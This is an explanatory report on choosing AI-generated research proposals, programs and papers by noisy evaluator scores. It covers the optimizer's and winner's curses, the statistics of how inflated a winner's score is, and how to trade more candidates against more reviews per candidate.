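# Selecting AI-generated research with noisy evaluators, and the optimizer's curse

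## How AI-generated research is chosen by score

Selection by score is a way to find good research among the many proposals, experiments or papers that an AI system produces. An evaluator scores each one, and people pursue those with the highest scores. A language model (a text-generating program like the one behind ChatGPT) can draft hundreds of research proposals in an afternoon, but few laboratories could test more than a handful.

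A *candidate* is any output considered for selection, whether an idea, an experiment, a program or a finished paper. The *judge*, or evaluator, assigns the scores, and can be a human reviewer, another language model, or a measurement such as a program's accuracy on a fixed set of test items. Every selection procedure generates candidates, scores them and keeps some, either once or repeatedly.

In a small example, a language model writes 16 research proposals on one topic, and a single reviewer scores each from 1 to 10. A team with money for one project funds the proposal with the top score.

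Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. They reasoned that only a small fraction would be good and that a ranking step could find those. Most of the ideas repeated earlier ones, and only about 200 per topic remained after a filter removed near-duplicates. Generating many candidates therefore helps little unless they differ from one another.

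### Four forms of selection

The simplest method is *best-of-n*, which means generating n candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, applied it to research abstracts. They trained a predictor to estimate from a paper's title and abstract how heavily later papers would cite it, had a language model write 32 candidate abstracts at a time, and kept the one with the highest predicted score. They chose 32 because the best of very few candidates is hardly better than a single draw, while with very many they expected the winner to be an abstract whose surface features happened to score well, with no real impact behind them.

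Picking the best of a group is also harder for a judge than comparing two candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had more trouble finding the one verified piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than telling it from a single flawed one. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but only one time in five to eight with the larger groups.

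In a *pairwise tournament*, a judge compares two candidates at a time and picks the better one, and each candidate's score comes from its wins and losses. Si and colleagues used this method because the language models they tried were poor at predicting a paper's review score directly, but could often tell an accepted conference paper from a rejected one when shown both. Their tournament followed the Swiss system used in chess. In each of five rounds, a proposal faced an opponent with a similar record and earned a point for a win. About six proposals out of 200 finish such a tournament with five wins. Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, instead uses Elo ratings, which also come from chess, as Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). Each new hypothesis starts at 1200 points and gains or loses points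 as it is compared with rivals, gaining more for beating a highly rated rival than a low-rated one.

A *tree search* creates new candidates by modifying earlier ones. It scores a few initial attempts, picks a promising one and produces modified versions of it, which become its branches. Then it scores the branches and picks again from anywhere in the tree, so it can return to an older branch when a newer one scores poorly. Yamada, Lange and colleagues organised machine-learning experiments this way in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*. A language model chooses which experiments to refine, and the best experiment of each stage becomes the root of the next stage's tree. Tree search can do much better than generating more separate candidates. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues present a tree search that clearly beat the best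 of 1,000 single attempts by a language model on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate predictive models.

An *evolutionary loop* maintains a population of candidates. In each generation, the loop takes some of the better-scoring candidates as parents, and a language model rewrites one parent (a *mutation*) or merges several (a *crossover*). The loop then scores the offspring and adds them to the population. Older evolutionary algorithms changed their candidates at random, but *EvoMaestro* (2026) explains that a language model's edits are deliberate and respond to what the program does. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this kind of loop to search for mathematical constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its evaluator as a fixed piece of code that runs each program and returns a number.

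These methods can be combined. Co-Scientist, for instance, also derives new hypotheses from its top-ranked ones and enters them in the same tournament. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) treats tree search and evolution as variants of one procedure, in which a "fitness" score is usually a proxy for a true value that can't be observed during the search. Best-of-n uses scores for one decision, whereas a tree search or an evolutionary loop also uses them to choose which candidates to build on, so an early scoring error can affect many later candidates.

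### Score and true quality

*True quality* is the value the selector wants and the score only estimates. For the 16 proposals, it might be how much the field would learn if a competent team carried out each one. If a proposal has true quality q and the judge's error is e, its score is s = q + e.

The error has two parts. *Noise* is error that averages to zero over repeated, independent scoring, such as the error from a reviewer being tired, misreading a paragraph, or having just read something brilliant. *Bias* is error that remains however many times the same kind of judge scores the proposal. If a reviewer and her colleagues all give confident, well-formatted proposals an extra point, averaging ten of their scores will not remove it. A bias that raises all 16 scores equally does not change the ranking, so only biases that favour some candidates over others can affect the choice.

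Whether an error counts as noise or bias can depend on who does the rescoring. One reviewer's dislike of a method affects her score every time she reads about it, but it averages out over a large and mixed panel. The distinction matters for language models because a model with its random sampling switched off gives nearly the same score each time, whether or not that score is right. Si and colleagues warned that replacing human reviewers with models may mean "trading variance for bias". The models' scores are more consistent, but perhaps because they rely on features unrelated to quality.

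The *standard deviation* of a set of numbers is roughly their typical distance from the average, and its square is the *variance*. Quantities that add up from many small independent influences tend to follow the *normal distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Suppose the true quality of the model's proposals is normally distributed with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them have a true quality between 4 and 6. Suppose also that the reviewer's error is pure noise, independent of true quality and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.73. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 1.73², or about 4, and a standard deviation of about 2.

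A spread of that size is realistic. Experts in language processing wrote 109 reviews of the AI ideas that Si and colleagues' ranker had put on top, and their overall scores averaged 4.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1.70. The example assumes how much of the spread reflects quality and how much reflects noise, which is hard to measure in practice.

Noise on this scale can easily change how proposals rank. Suppose proposal 3 has a true quality of 6.5, but its opening page puts the reviewer off and it gets a 5. Proposal 11 has a true quality of 5.2 and gets an 8. Only about one proposal in 19 is scored too high by 2.8 points or more, but among 16 proposals it is more likely than not that at least one will be, and that proposal has a good chance of being chosen. This causes the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the best-scoring option to be worse than its score.

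*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (negative values mean that one falls as the other rises). The judge's *accuracy*, r, is the correlation between score and true quality among the competing candidates. In the example, r is 0.5, so the reviewer gives the better of two randomly drawn proposals the higher score two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Real differences in quality account for only a quarter of the variance in her scores. That share is the *reliability* of the scores, and it equals r squared when the scoring errors are pure noise.

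An evaluator can agree fairly well with reference labels overall and still be poor at ranking the candidates that compete with one another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole collection, but at only 0.27 among the four answers to a single question. Much of the overall agreement arose because some questions got worse answers than others from every chatbot, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same question. Similarly, a reviewer of proposals could look accurate by knowing which topics attract better proposals, and still be close to guessing among 16 proposals on one topic.

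### Why research is hard to score

A research proposal may wait years to be tested, and most never are because nobody carries them out. Citations, the usual stand-in for impact, also arrive late, so Li and Jacobson had to train their predictor on how papers fared up to five years after publication. Running the experiments would test ideas directly, but *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that nobody can run hundreds of them just to sort ideas, so evaluators fall back on judgments of "excitement" or "novelty". These are poor substitutes because many AI research ideas that look promising turn out not to work, which is the starting point of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* (2026) rate feasibility and expected success as separate items for the same reason.

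Even a well-funded project such as Co-Scientist can have little direct evidence that its ranking works. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that its Elo ratings do not rest on independent ground truth and that large-scale experimental validation is infeasible. In one study, they gave cancer specialists 30 of the system's top-ranked suggestions for drugs against a form of leukaemia. The specialists picked five for laboratory testing, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. The result is encouraging for the drugs but is weak evidence about the ranking, because all five came from the top of the list and were also selected by specialists.

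Judges often disagree with one another when no outcome is available. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether the ideas that one half scored in the top and bottom quarters got matching verdicts from the other half. The verdicts matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gave 71.9% for finished papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, so part of the disagreement comes from judging an idea before anyone has results.

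Automated judges disagree too. Li and Jacobson compared abstracts chosen with their citation predictor against abstracts chosen with a general language model. A second language model, acting as referee, preferred the first language model's choices in 62% of trials and the predictor's in 22%. The predictor scored the same pairs and rated its own choices higher 96% of the time. Neither result shows which abstracts would have led to better research, because the predictor was almost certain to favour its own choices and the referee may have similar preferences to the first language model.

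A candidate that is a program can be scored by running it on test data, but the score is still noisy because the test set is finite. If a program is right 80% of the time on all data of its kind, its score varies with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points between samples of 1,000 items, and 4 points between samples of 100. Competing programs often differ by less than that. The error is also hard to notice, because running the same program again on the same items gives the same score. It shows up only on new items. Aygün and colleagues therefore used one dataset, the *selection set*, to search for methods of analysing genetic data, and reported results on others, the *held-out sets*. In some mathematical problems, however, the goal is a construction whose size a computer can calculate exactly, so the score is the true quality.

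### Choosing outputs and training a model

Selecting a proposal doesn't change the model that wrote it. After the reviewer picks one of the 16 proposals, the model's next 16 will be about as good on average, and as varied, as the last. Reinforcement learning, a common method of training on the scores, repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. This shifts everything the model writes afterwards towards whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, and the model can end up producing kinds of output that it would almost never have written before. A selector can choose only from what the model already writes, which limits both the gain and the damage. Some systems fall between the two. Co-Scientist, for example, adds a summary of the criticisms that recur in its reviews and debates to the prompts, the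 written instructions, of later rounds, so new hypotheses respond to earlier verdicts although the model's parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the winner among the 16 proposals has a score of 8.5. Before funding it, the team would want to know how much to trust that score and how much better the winner is than a proposal picked at random. The winner may be well below 8.5 in true quality and still be enough better than a random pick to make the selection worthwhile.

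## Why the chosen output's score is too high

Suppose the reviewer had scored only one of the 16 proposals and given it 8.5. If her error is pure noise, she would be as likely to overrate a proposal as to underrate it. But the team picked the highest-scoring of the 16, and a proposal she overrated had a better chance of ranking first than one she underrated. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even though she treats every proposal fairly.

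*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved that this holds in general when people choose the option with the highest score, and gave the effect its name. Smith and Winkler wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of a company's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They used an option's "true value" to mean the value an analyst would find with unlimited time and money. A company might pay a consultant $50,000 for an estimate when working out the true value would cost millions.

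### The theorem and its proof

A score is *unbiased* if its error averages to zero. By the theorem, if scores are unbiased and the selector always takes the top one, the winner's true quality is on average no higher than its score. W is the candidate with the highest score, and B is the one with the highest true quality. They may be the same candidate, but the selector can't tell. A score is written s, and a true quality is written q.

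1. W has the top score, so s_W is at least s_B.
2. B is truly the best, so q_B is at least q_W.
3. W's inflation is s_W − q_W. Replacing s_W with s_B can only make this smaller, and so can replacing q_W with q_B. The inflation is therefore at least s_B − q_B, which is the judge's error on B.
4. B's score is unbiased, so its error averages zero over many rescorings. W's inflation is never less than that error, so its average is zero or more.

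These steps don't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent, or the scores to be equally noisy. Only the last step requires unbiasedness, and only for B.

Suppose proposal 3 (true quality 6.5, score 5) is the best of the 16, but proposal 11 (true quality 5.2, score 8) wins. The winner's inflation of 2.8 points is the sum of the error in the best proposal's score (−1.5), the winner's lead over the best proposal in score (3), and the best proposal's lead over the winner in true quality (1.3). The first part averages zero over many rescorings, and the other two are never negative.

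The average inflation is therefore zero only if both leads are always zero, meaning B gets the top score every time. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) states the condition as certainty of choosing the best option, which is right when one option is strictly better than the rest. If all the options are equally good, the selector can't choose wrongly, but the inflation is usually large because a different option gets a lucky score each time. With independent, normally distributed errors, the inflation can become tiny but never reaches zero, because every option has some chance of getting the top score.

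### How the inflation grows with the number of candidates

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average. This error grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the estimates, so a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.73 points would overrate the highest-scoring of three equally good proposals by about 1.5 points on average.

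The average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) is the *expected maximum*, κ(n). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution behind it. The largest of n errors is below some value only if all of them are, and when the errors are independent, the chance of that is the chance for a single error multiplied by itself n times. One error is less than a standard deviation above zero 84% of the time, but all 16 are only about 6% of the time. As a formula, which Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives in a more general form,

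κ(n) = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. A computer can evaluate the integral for any n.

With 10 equally good options, the winner's score is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. With 100 it is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. About one error in 740 is more than three standard deviations too high, but only one in about 32,000 is more than four. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) gives a simple upper limit, √(2 ln n), which shows the slowdown but is far too high for small n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a much closer formula, (0.2069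 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For a million options the result is about 4.9, only about 1.6 standard deviations more than for a thousand.

This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed. If they followed an exponential distribution, in which large overestimates are much more common, the highest-scoring of 10 equally good candidates would have a score 1.9 standard deviations too high, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have a score 6.5 too high. A reviewer who is usually careful but occasionally misreads a proposal completely could therefore inflate the winner's score in a large pool by much more than κ(n) suggests.

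The overestimate can be large. If all 16 proposals had a true quality of 5, the winner would still score about 8.1 on average, which is about 3.1 points (1.77 × 1.73) too high. Or suppose a system writes 1,000 programs that are each right 80% of the time, and someone tests each program on its own random sample of 1,000 items. The top-scoring program will appear to be about 84% accurate.

The errors average zero over all the candidates, so if the winner's error is positive, the losers' errors must be negative on average. With three equally good candidates, the two losers score 0.42 standard deviations too low on average. The winner's lead over them is therefore overstated by even more than its score is.

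### When the candidates really differ

Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case", because even a perfect judge could not tell the options apart. The further apart the true values are, the more often the best option wins, and its own score is unbiased. They showed this with three options whose true values were −Δ, 0 and +Δ, keeping the standard deviation of the noise at 1.

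Smith and Winkler's original inflation figures for this example were wrong. After Tim Nieman, a consultant, alerted them, they published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) and attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation. The original probabilities of choosing the best option were correct.

| Separation Δ | Chance that the best option wins | Inflation as published in 2006 | Corrected inflation |
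|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

As the separation between the options grows, the inflation falls much more slowly than it does in the original figures. At a separation of 1.0, the selector picks the best option almost three times in four, but the winner's score is still too high by more than half a standard deviation of the noise. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the original page, including the old figures.

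The old figures appear to correctly measure a different quantity, the average gap between the winner's score and the true value of the *best* option, whichever option won. At a separation of 1.0 that gap is 0.22. The remaining 0.32 of the inflation is true value that the selector loses by sometimes choosing a worse option. As the options separate, the gap to the best option shrinks quickly, but the selector still makes occasional wrong choices, and each one loses more true value.

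### When the errors are related

The figures so far assume that the judge's errors on different candidates are independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share an input. If a company compares several strategies for one research project, every estimate may depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. A wrong guess then raises or lowers all the estimates.

They illustrate the effect with two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the selector picks one that is. With errors of one point, the winner's estimate is then 0.5 points too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so it is right on average. If the errors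 are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the winner's estimate is inflated by a full point.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that all the candidates are equally good, their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have the same positive correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part shared by all the candidates and a part specific to that candidate. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero over many rescorings. Only the specific part, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), inflates the winner's score on average. The inflation is κ(n) · σ · √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

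This applies when many programs are scored on the same test set. Items that are hard for one program are often hard for the others too, so an unusually easy test set raises all their scores. If the errors of the 1,000 programs had a correlation of 0.75, the best would appear to be about 82% accurate instead of 84%. An estimate of the inflation based only on the test set's size will therefore tend to be too high.

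The shared error matters again when someone compares the winner with something the judge did not score in the same sitting. If a reviewer reads all 16 proposals in a generous mood, the winner can look better than a project that a stricter colleague scored last year.

### From oil leases to single decision makers

The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* on competitive bidding in high-risk situations. Early buyers of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico often paid more than the leases were worth. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a chapter of an economics textbook, explains that this happened because each company estimates how much a tract is worth, and the company that overestimates it most tends to win. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

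An auction of this kind is like the worst case above, because the tract is worth roughly the same to every company. Each company estimates that value, and the highest estimate wins. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, found in an experiment that the winner's curse grew with the number of bidders and with their uncertainty about the item's value. The formula for equally good candidates, κ(n) times the standard deviation of the error, likewise increases with both the number of estimates and their uncertainty.

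Brown (1974) examined why a firm's revenue estimates for the capital projects it chooses appear to be biased. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between what a decision maker gets and what she expected *postdecision surprise*. Smith and Winkler adopted the term, and their theorem implies that someone who always picks the highest estimate will be disappointed on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two co-authors found the same bias independently in a 2007 paper, as Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer's curse*. They studied a decision maker who faces many small choices, picks the option that looks better in each, and then averages the estimates for the chosen options to value the whole plan. Averaging does not remove the bias, because every estimate in the average was selected in a way that favours overestimates.

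Marks (2013) notes in *The Satisficer's Curse* that the winner's curse requires bidders to compete, usually for an item with a common value, whereas the optimizer's curse needs only one person choosing among uncertain prospects. A bidder sees only her own estimate and overpays if it is too high. She can protect herself by bidding below her estimate, by an amount that depends on how many rivals she has and how they bid. A team choosing among 16 proposals sees all the scores and pays the same whichever it funds. An inflated score costs the team money only if it also uses the score for another decision, such as how much to spend.

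Many writers now use "winner's curse" for both. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) applies it to policies chosen using estimates from data, with no auction involved.

### Accepting everything above a threshold

A score can be inflated even when candidates don't compete with one another. Suppose the team receives a single proposal and will fund it if the reviewer scores it 7 or higher. The proposal's true quality is 6, and the reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1.73, as before. She will score it 7 or higher about 28% of the time, and in those cases her score will average about 8.1, roughly two points too high.

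Her errors average zero over all possible scorings, but the team acts only on scorings where her error was at least +1, and those errors must average above zero. The same is true for any fixed threshold and any true quality, as long as the score has some chance of falling below the threshold. Marks calls this the *satisficer's curse*, after the economists' term for someone who accepts whatever is good enough, and considers it the most general of the three curses. Best-of-n is almost a case of it, since a candidate wins by scoring above the highest score among its rivals, but that threshold changes from one pool to the next.

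A laboratory that uses an automated judge to keep every idea scoring above 7 is subject to the satisficer's curse. The average score of the ideas it keeps will be too high, even though it didn't select only the top-scoring idea. Raising the threshold increases that average, but part of the increase is also error.

### Why the top score can still be the right choice

The theorem is about how much to trust the winner's score, and it doesn't imply that another candidate would have been a better choice. Gelman makes the same point about his decision trees, where the optimizer's decisions aren't bad but their estimated values are too high.

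*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two questions for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the one that does best. The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's score minus its true value, which this report calls inflation. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus that of the winner. The selective curse is always the sum of the other two. In the example of proposals 3 and 11, the inflation of 2.8 points is the sum of a global curse of 1.5 and a regret of 1.3.

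Regret depends only on which option the company launches. Subtracting three points from every score would make the winner's estimate much more realistic, but it wouldn't change the choice or the regret. In simulations where the options really differed, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest average led to the lowest regret, although it overestimated the winner's value. A higher score means a higher expected true quality when every score is equally noisy, the errors are normally distributed, and the selector knows nothing else about the candidates. If some scores are noisier than others, an option with a slightly lower but more reliable score can be the better choice. Shrinkage accounts for this by pulling each score towards the average, with noisier scores pulled further.

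The inflation can lead to a bad decision when the alternative is outside the pool. Berman and colleagues describe a company that has a well-tested product and tries several new versions, most of which are probably no better. The top-scoring new version will often appear to beat the existing product through luck alone, and the company may pay to switch for no gain. A research team faces the same risk when it decides whether to fund the winner of 16 or a project it already knows is good.

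The theorem is also about averages, so a particular winner may deserve its score or even a higher one. If three candidates are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the winner is underrated only when all three scores are too low, which happens one time in eight. With 16 such candidates, it happens about once in 65,000 times. Underrated winners are more common when the candidates differ in quality, because a very good proposal can win even when its score is too low.

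A disappointing result does not prove that selection was to blame. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2021) distinguishes the bias that comes from selection from a systematic bias in the estimates themselves. If a judge overrates every proposal by one point, the team will be disappointed by one point on average even if it chooses at random, and choosing the top score adds the optimizer's curse to that. The size of the optimizer's curse depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences in quality, and so does the winner's expected advantage over a random pick.

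## How much true quality a noisy judge can gain

If quality and noise are both normally distributed, we can calculate how much of the winner's lead in score is real and how much is error.

### The normal model

Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_q, and the judge's error is normally distributed noise, independent of quality. The scores then have a larger standard deviation, σ_s, and the judge's accuracy r equals σ_q/σ_s. For the 16 proposals, σ_q is 1 point and σ_s is 2 points, so r is 0.5.

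1. The scores are n independent draws from a normal distribution, so the highest is on average κ(n) · σ_s above the average score.
2. A candidate's lead in score is its lead in quality plus its error. Quality produces a share r² of the variance of that sum. When both parts are normal and independent, the same share of any given lead is real on average. With r = 0.5, a proposal that scores 4 points above average is on average 1 point better than average.
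3. Once the winner's own score is known, the rivals' scores carry no further information about its error. Step 2 therefore applies to the winner too, and its expected lead in quality is r² · σ_s · κ(n).

Since r · σ_s is the same as σ_q, the winner's true gain over a random candidate and the inflation of its score are, on average,

gain = r · σ_q · κ(n)

inflation = (1 − r²) · σ_s · κ(n).

For 16 candidates κ(n) is 1.77, so the winning proposal's expected score is about 8.5, which is 3.53 points above the average of 5. Of that lead, 0.88 points are true quality and the other 2.65 are inflation from the judge's noise. Because σ_q is 1 point, these figures are the same in standard deviations of quality. The winner's expected true quality is about 5.9, which is better than about 81% of the model's proposals.

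Individual winners vary around that figure. Among proposals that score 8.5, true quality has a standard deviation of σ_q√(1 − r²), or 0.87 points, so about 15% of them are worse than the average proposal. A team that already has a project it knows to be worth 6.5 should fund that project, even though the new winner scores two points higher.

### The breeder's equation and regression to the mean

Plant and animal breeders use the same arithmetic. A breeder picks the plants with the highest yield, but yield depends partly on genes and partly on soil and weather. The *breeder's equation* is R = h² · S, where S is how much more the selected plants yield than average, h² (the *heritability*) is the share of the variance in yield that comes from genes, and R is the genetic improvement. Heritability corresponds to the reliability of a judge's scores, and S to how far the winner's score exceeds the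 average. For the 16 proposals, R = 0.25 × 3.53 = 0.88, as before.

*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* writes S as selection intensity times the standard deviation of the measured trait. When the breeder keeps only the best plant, the intensity is κ(n). *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* includes accuracy, so the gain is intensity times accuracy times the genetic standard deviation, as in the gain formula above. Both papers also divide by the length of a breeding cycle, because breeders repeat the selection every generation.

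The offspring of a high-yielding plant inherit its genes but not the good weather that helped it, so on average they yield less than their parent did. This is *regression to the mean*, and it also happens when a winning proposal is reviewed again. If another equally accurate reviewer scored the proposal afresh, the average score would be about 5.9 instead of 8.5, even though the proposal had not changed. A team that revised the proposal between the two reviews could easily blame the revision for the lower score by mistake.

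Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked how much of a winner's lead is real when language models rewrite their own instructions. From each group of four rewrites, they picked the one with the best accuracy on a small set of test items, then measured all four on other items. When they selected on 16 items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its lead on the other items, depending on the task and model. Across nine settings and several test-set sizes, the share implied by the normal model was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. That is a good fit, but Hu and Tang took the normal model's inputs from the same data, so the check tests the model's form, not whether a team could have forecast the result.

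### A better judge or more candidates

The table gives the winner's average true gain over a random candidate, in standard deviations of quality.

| Accuracy r | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The gain is proportional to the judge's accuracy, r, but grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. At r = 0.5, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes more than 60 times the work and does not quite double the gain. A judge with r = 0.6 gains 1.06 standard deviations of quality from 16 candidates. A judge with r = 0.3 would need κ(n) = 3.53 to match that, which takes nearly 3,000 candidates. Although the real gain would be the same, the winner of the 3,000 would appear to be 11.8 standard deviations of quality above average,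 and the winner of the 16 only 2.9.

*Recovery* is the gain from a real judge as a share of the gain from a perfect one. A perfect judge gains σ_q · κ(n), so under the normal model recovery equals r at every n. Landesberg gives the same result, and his comparison of five language-model judges fits it well. The judges' correlations with the reference labels among answers to the same question were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and their recoveries were 69%, 44%, 48%, 24% and 19%, respectively. In his other data, recovery was sometimes far from the correlation. On one public benchmark a correlation of 0.63 went with a recovery of 87%, and in a pilot with only 24 questions a correlation of 0.29 went with a recovery of 2%.

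The prediction that recovery stays the same as n grows also has some support. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) generated quick drafts of AI videos, had an automatic judge score them, and produced only the winner at full quality. Among the videos for one prompt, the typical rank correlation between the scores of the drafts and those of the full versions was 0.905. Choosing by draft kept between 90% and 96% of the gain for pools of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 videos. The same judge scored drafts and full versions, so the experiment tests only the effect of the noise that drafting adds, not whether the judge's taste in videos is any good.

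### Averaging several reviews

A team can make its judge more accurate by collecting several reviews of each candidate and averaging them. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the noise variance of the average of k reviews is one k-th of that of a single review, while the variance from quality stays the same. If one review has reliability R, the average of k reviews has reliability

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

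This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 for psychological tests. A reviewer with accuracy r = 0.5 has reliability R = 0.25. Averaging four reviews raises the reliability to 0.57 and the accuracy to 0.76. For the 16 proposals, this raises the true gain from 0.88 to 1.34 and cuts the inflation from 2.65 to 1.00. Each further review helps less, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 12 reviews.

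A reliability of 0.25 is about right for real grant reviews. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews from four research funders, estimates that the reliability of a single review ranges from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders, and that of an application's average score from 0.50 to 0.65. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average score would need about 18 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8 if a single review's is 0.18, and about 10 if it is 0.29. The reliability estimates are based on agreement between reviewers, so they count errors that all reviewers share as quality, and the true accuracy may be lower.

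### Splitting a fixed budget

On a fixed budget, more reviews per candidate mean fewer candidates. Suppose the team can afford 64 reviews, each with r = 0.5, and candidates cost almost nothing to generate. The table shows the average results in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Reviews each | Accuracy of the average | Winner's lead in score | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
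| 64 | 1 | 0.50 | 4.69 | 1.17 | 3.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.63 | 3.27 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.76 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |

With 64 reviews in total, 16 candidates with four reviews each do best, and 32 with two each are nearly as good, because adding reviews per candidate helps more than adding candidates only at first. Starting from 16 candidates with one review each, another 16 reviews raise the gain by 17% if they are used on new candidates and by 26% if they are used to review the original 16 again. Once each candidate has four reviews, doubling either the candidates or the reviews per candidate raises the gain by less than 20%, and adding reviews is no longer better than adding candidates.

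The team would pick the wrong split if it judged only by the winner's score. Reviewing 64 proposals once each gives by far the highest winning score, 4.69 standard deviations above average, but three quarters of that lead is inflation.

With a total of 64 reviews to divide among candidates, noisier reviewers call for more reviews per candidate. With reviews of accuracy 0.3, 8 candidates with eight reviews each and 16 with four each both gain about 0.95 in true quality, while 64 with one each gain only 0.70. With accuracy 0.7, the best of these splits is 32 candidates with two reviews each, which gains 1.68, but reviewing all 64 once gains almost as much (1.64).

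Reviewing each candidate only once is even more wasteful when candidates are expensive to produce. A finished experiment can cost far more than a review of it, unlike a one-page idea. Suppose each candidate costs as much as four reviews. The same budget then covers either 12 candidates with one review each, for a gain of 0.81, or 8 candidates with four reviews each, for a gain of 1.08. The gain from four reviews is now a third larger than the gain from one, compared with 14% larger when candidates were free.

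Errors that the reviewers share have the opposite effect, because averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose a third of each reviewer's error variance is shared by everyone who reads the same proposal. The accuracy then never exceeds 0.71, however many reviews the team averages. The 16 candidates with four reviews each now gain only 1.12, less than the 1.17 from 64 candidates with one review each. The best option is 32 candidates with two reviews each, which gains 1.19. If the errors are entirely shared, extra reviews don't improve accuracy at all.

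One score is enough to rule out most candidates, so extra reviews help more when they go to the leaders. Landesberg simulated a simple version of this with a language-model judge and four answers per question. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring the top two only when they were close, picked the right answer 51.0% of the time with an average of 7.7 scores per question. Scoring each answer only once was right 48.4% of the time, and scoring each five times reached 51.4% but took 20 scores per question.

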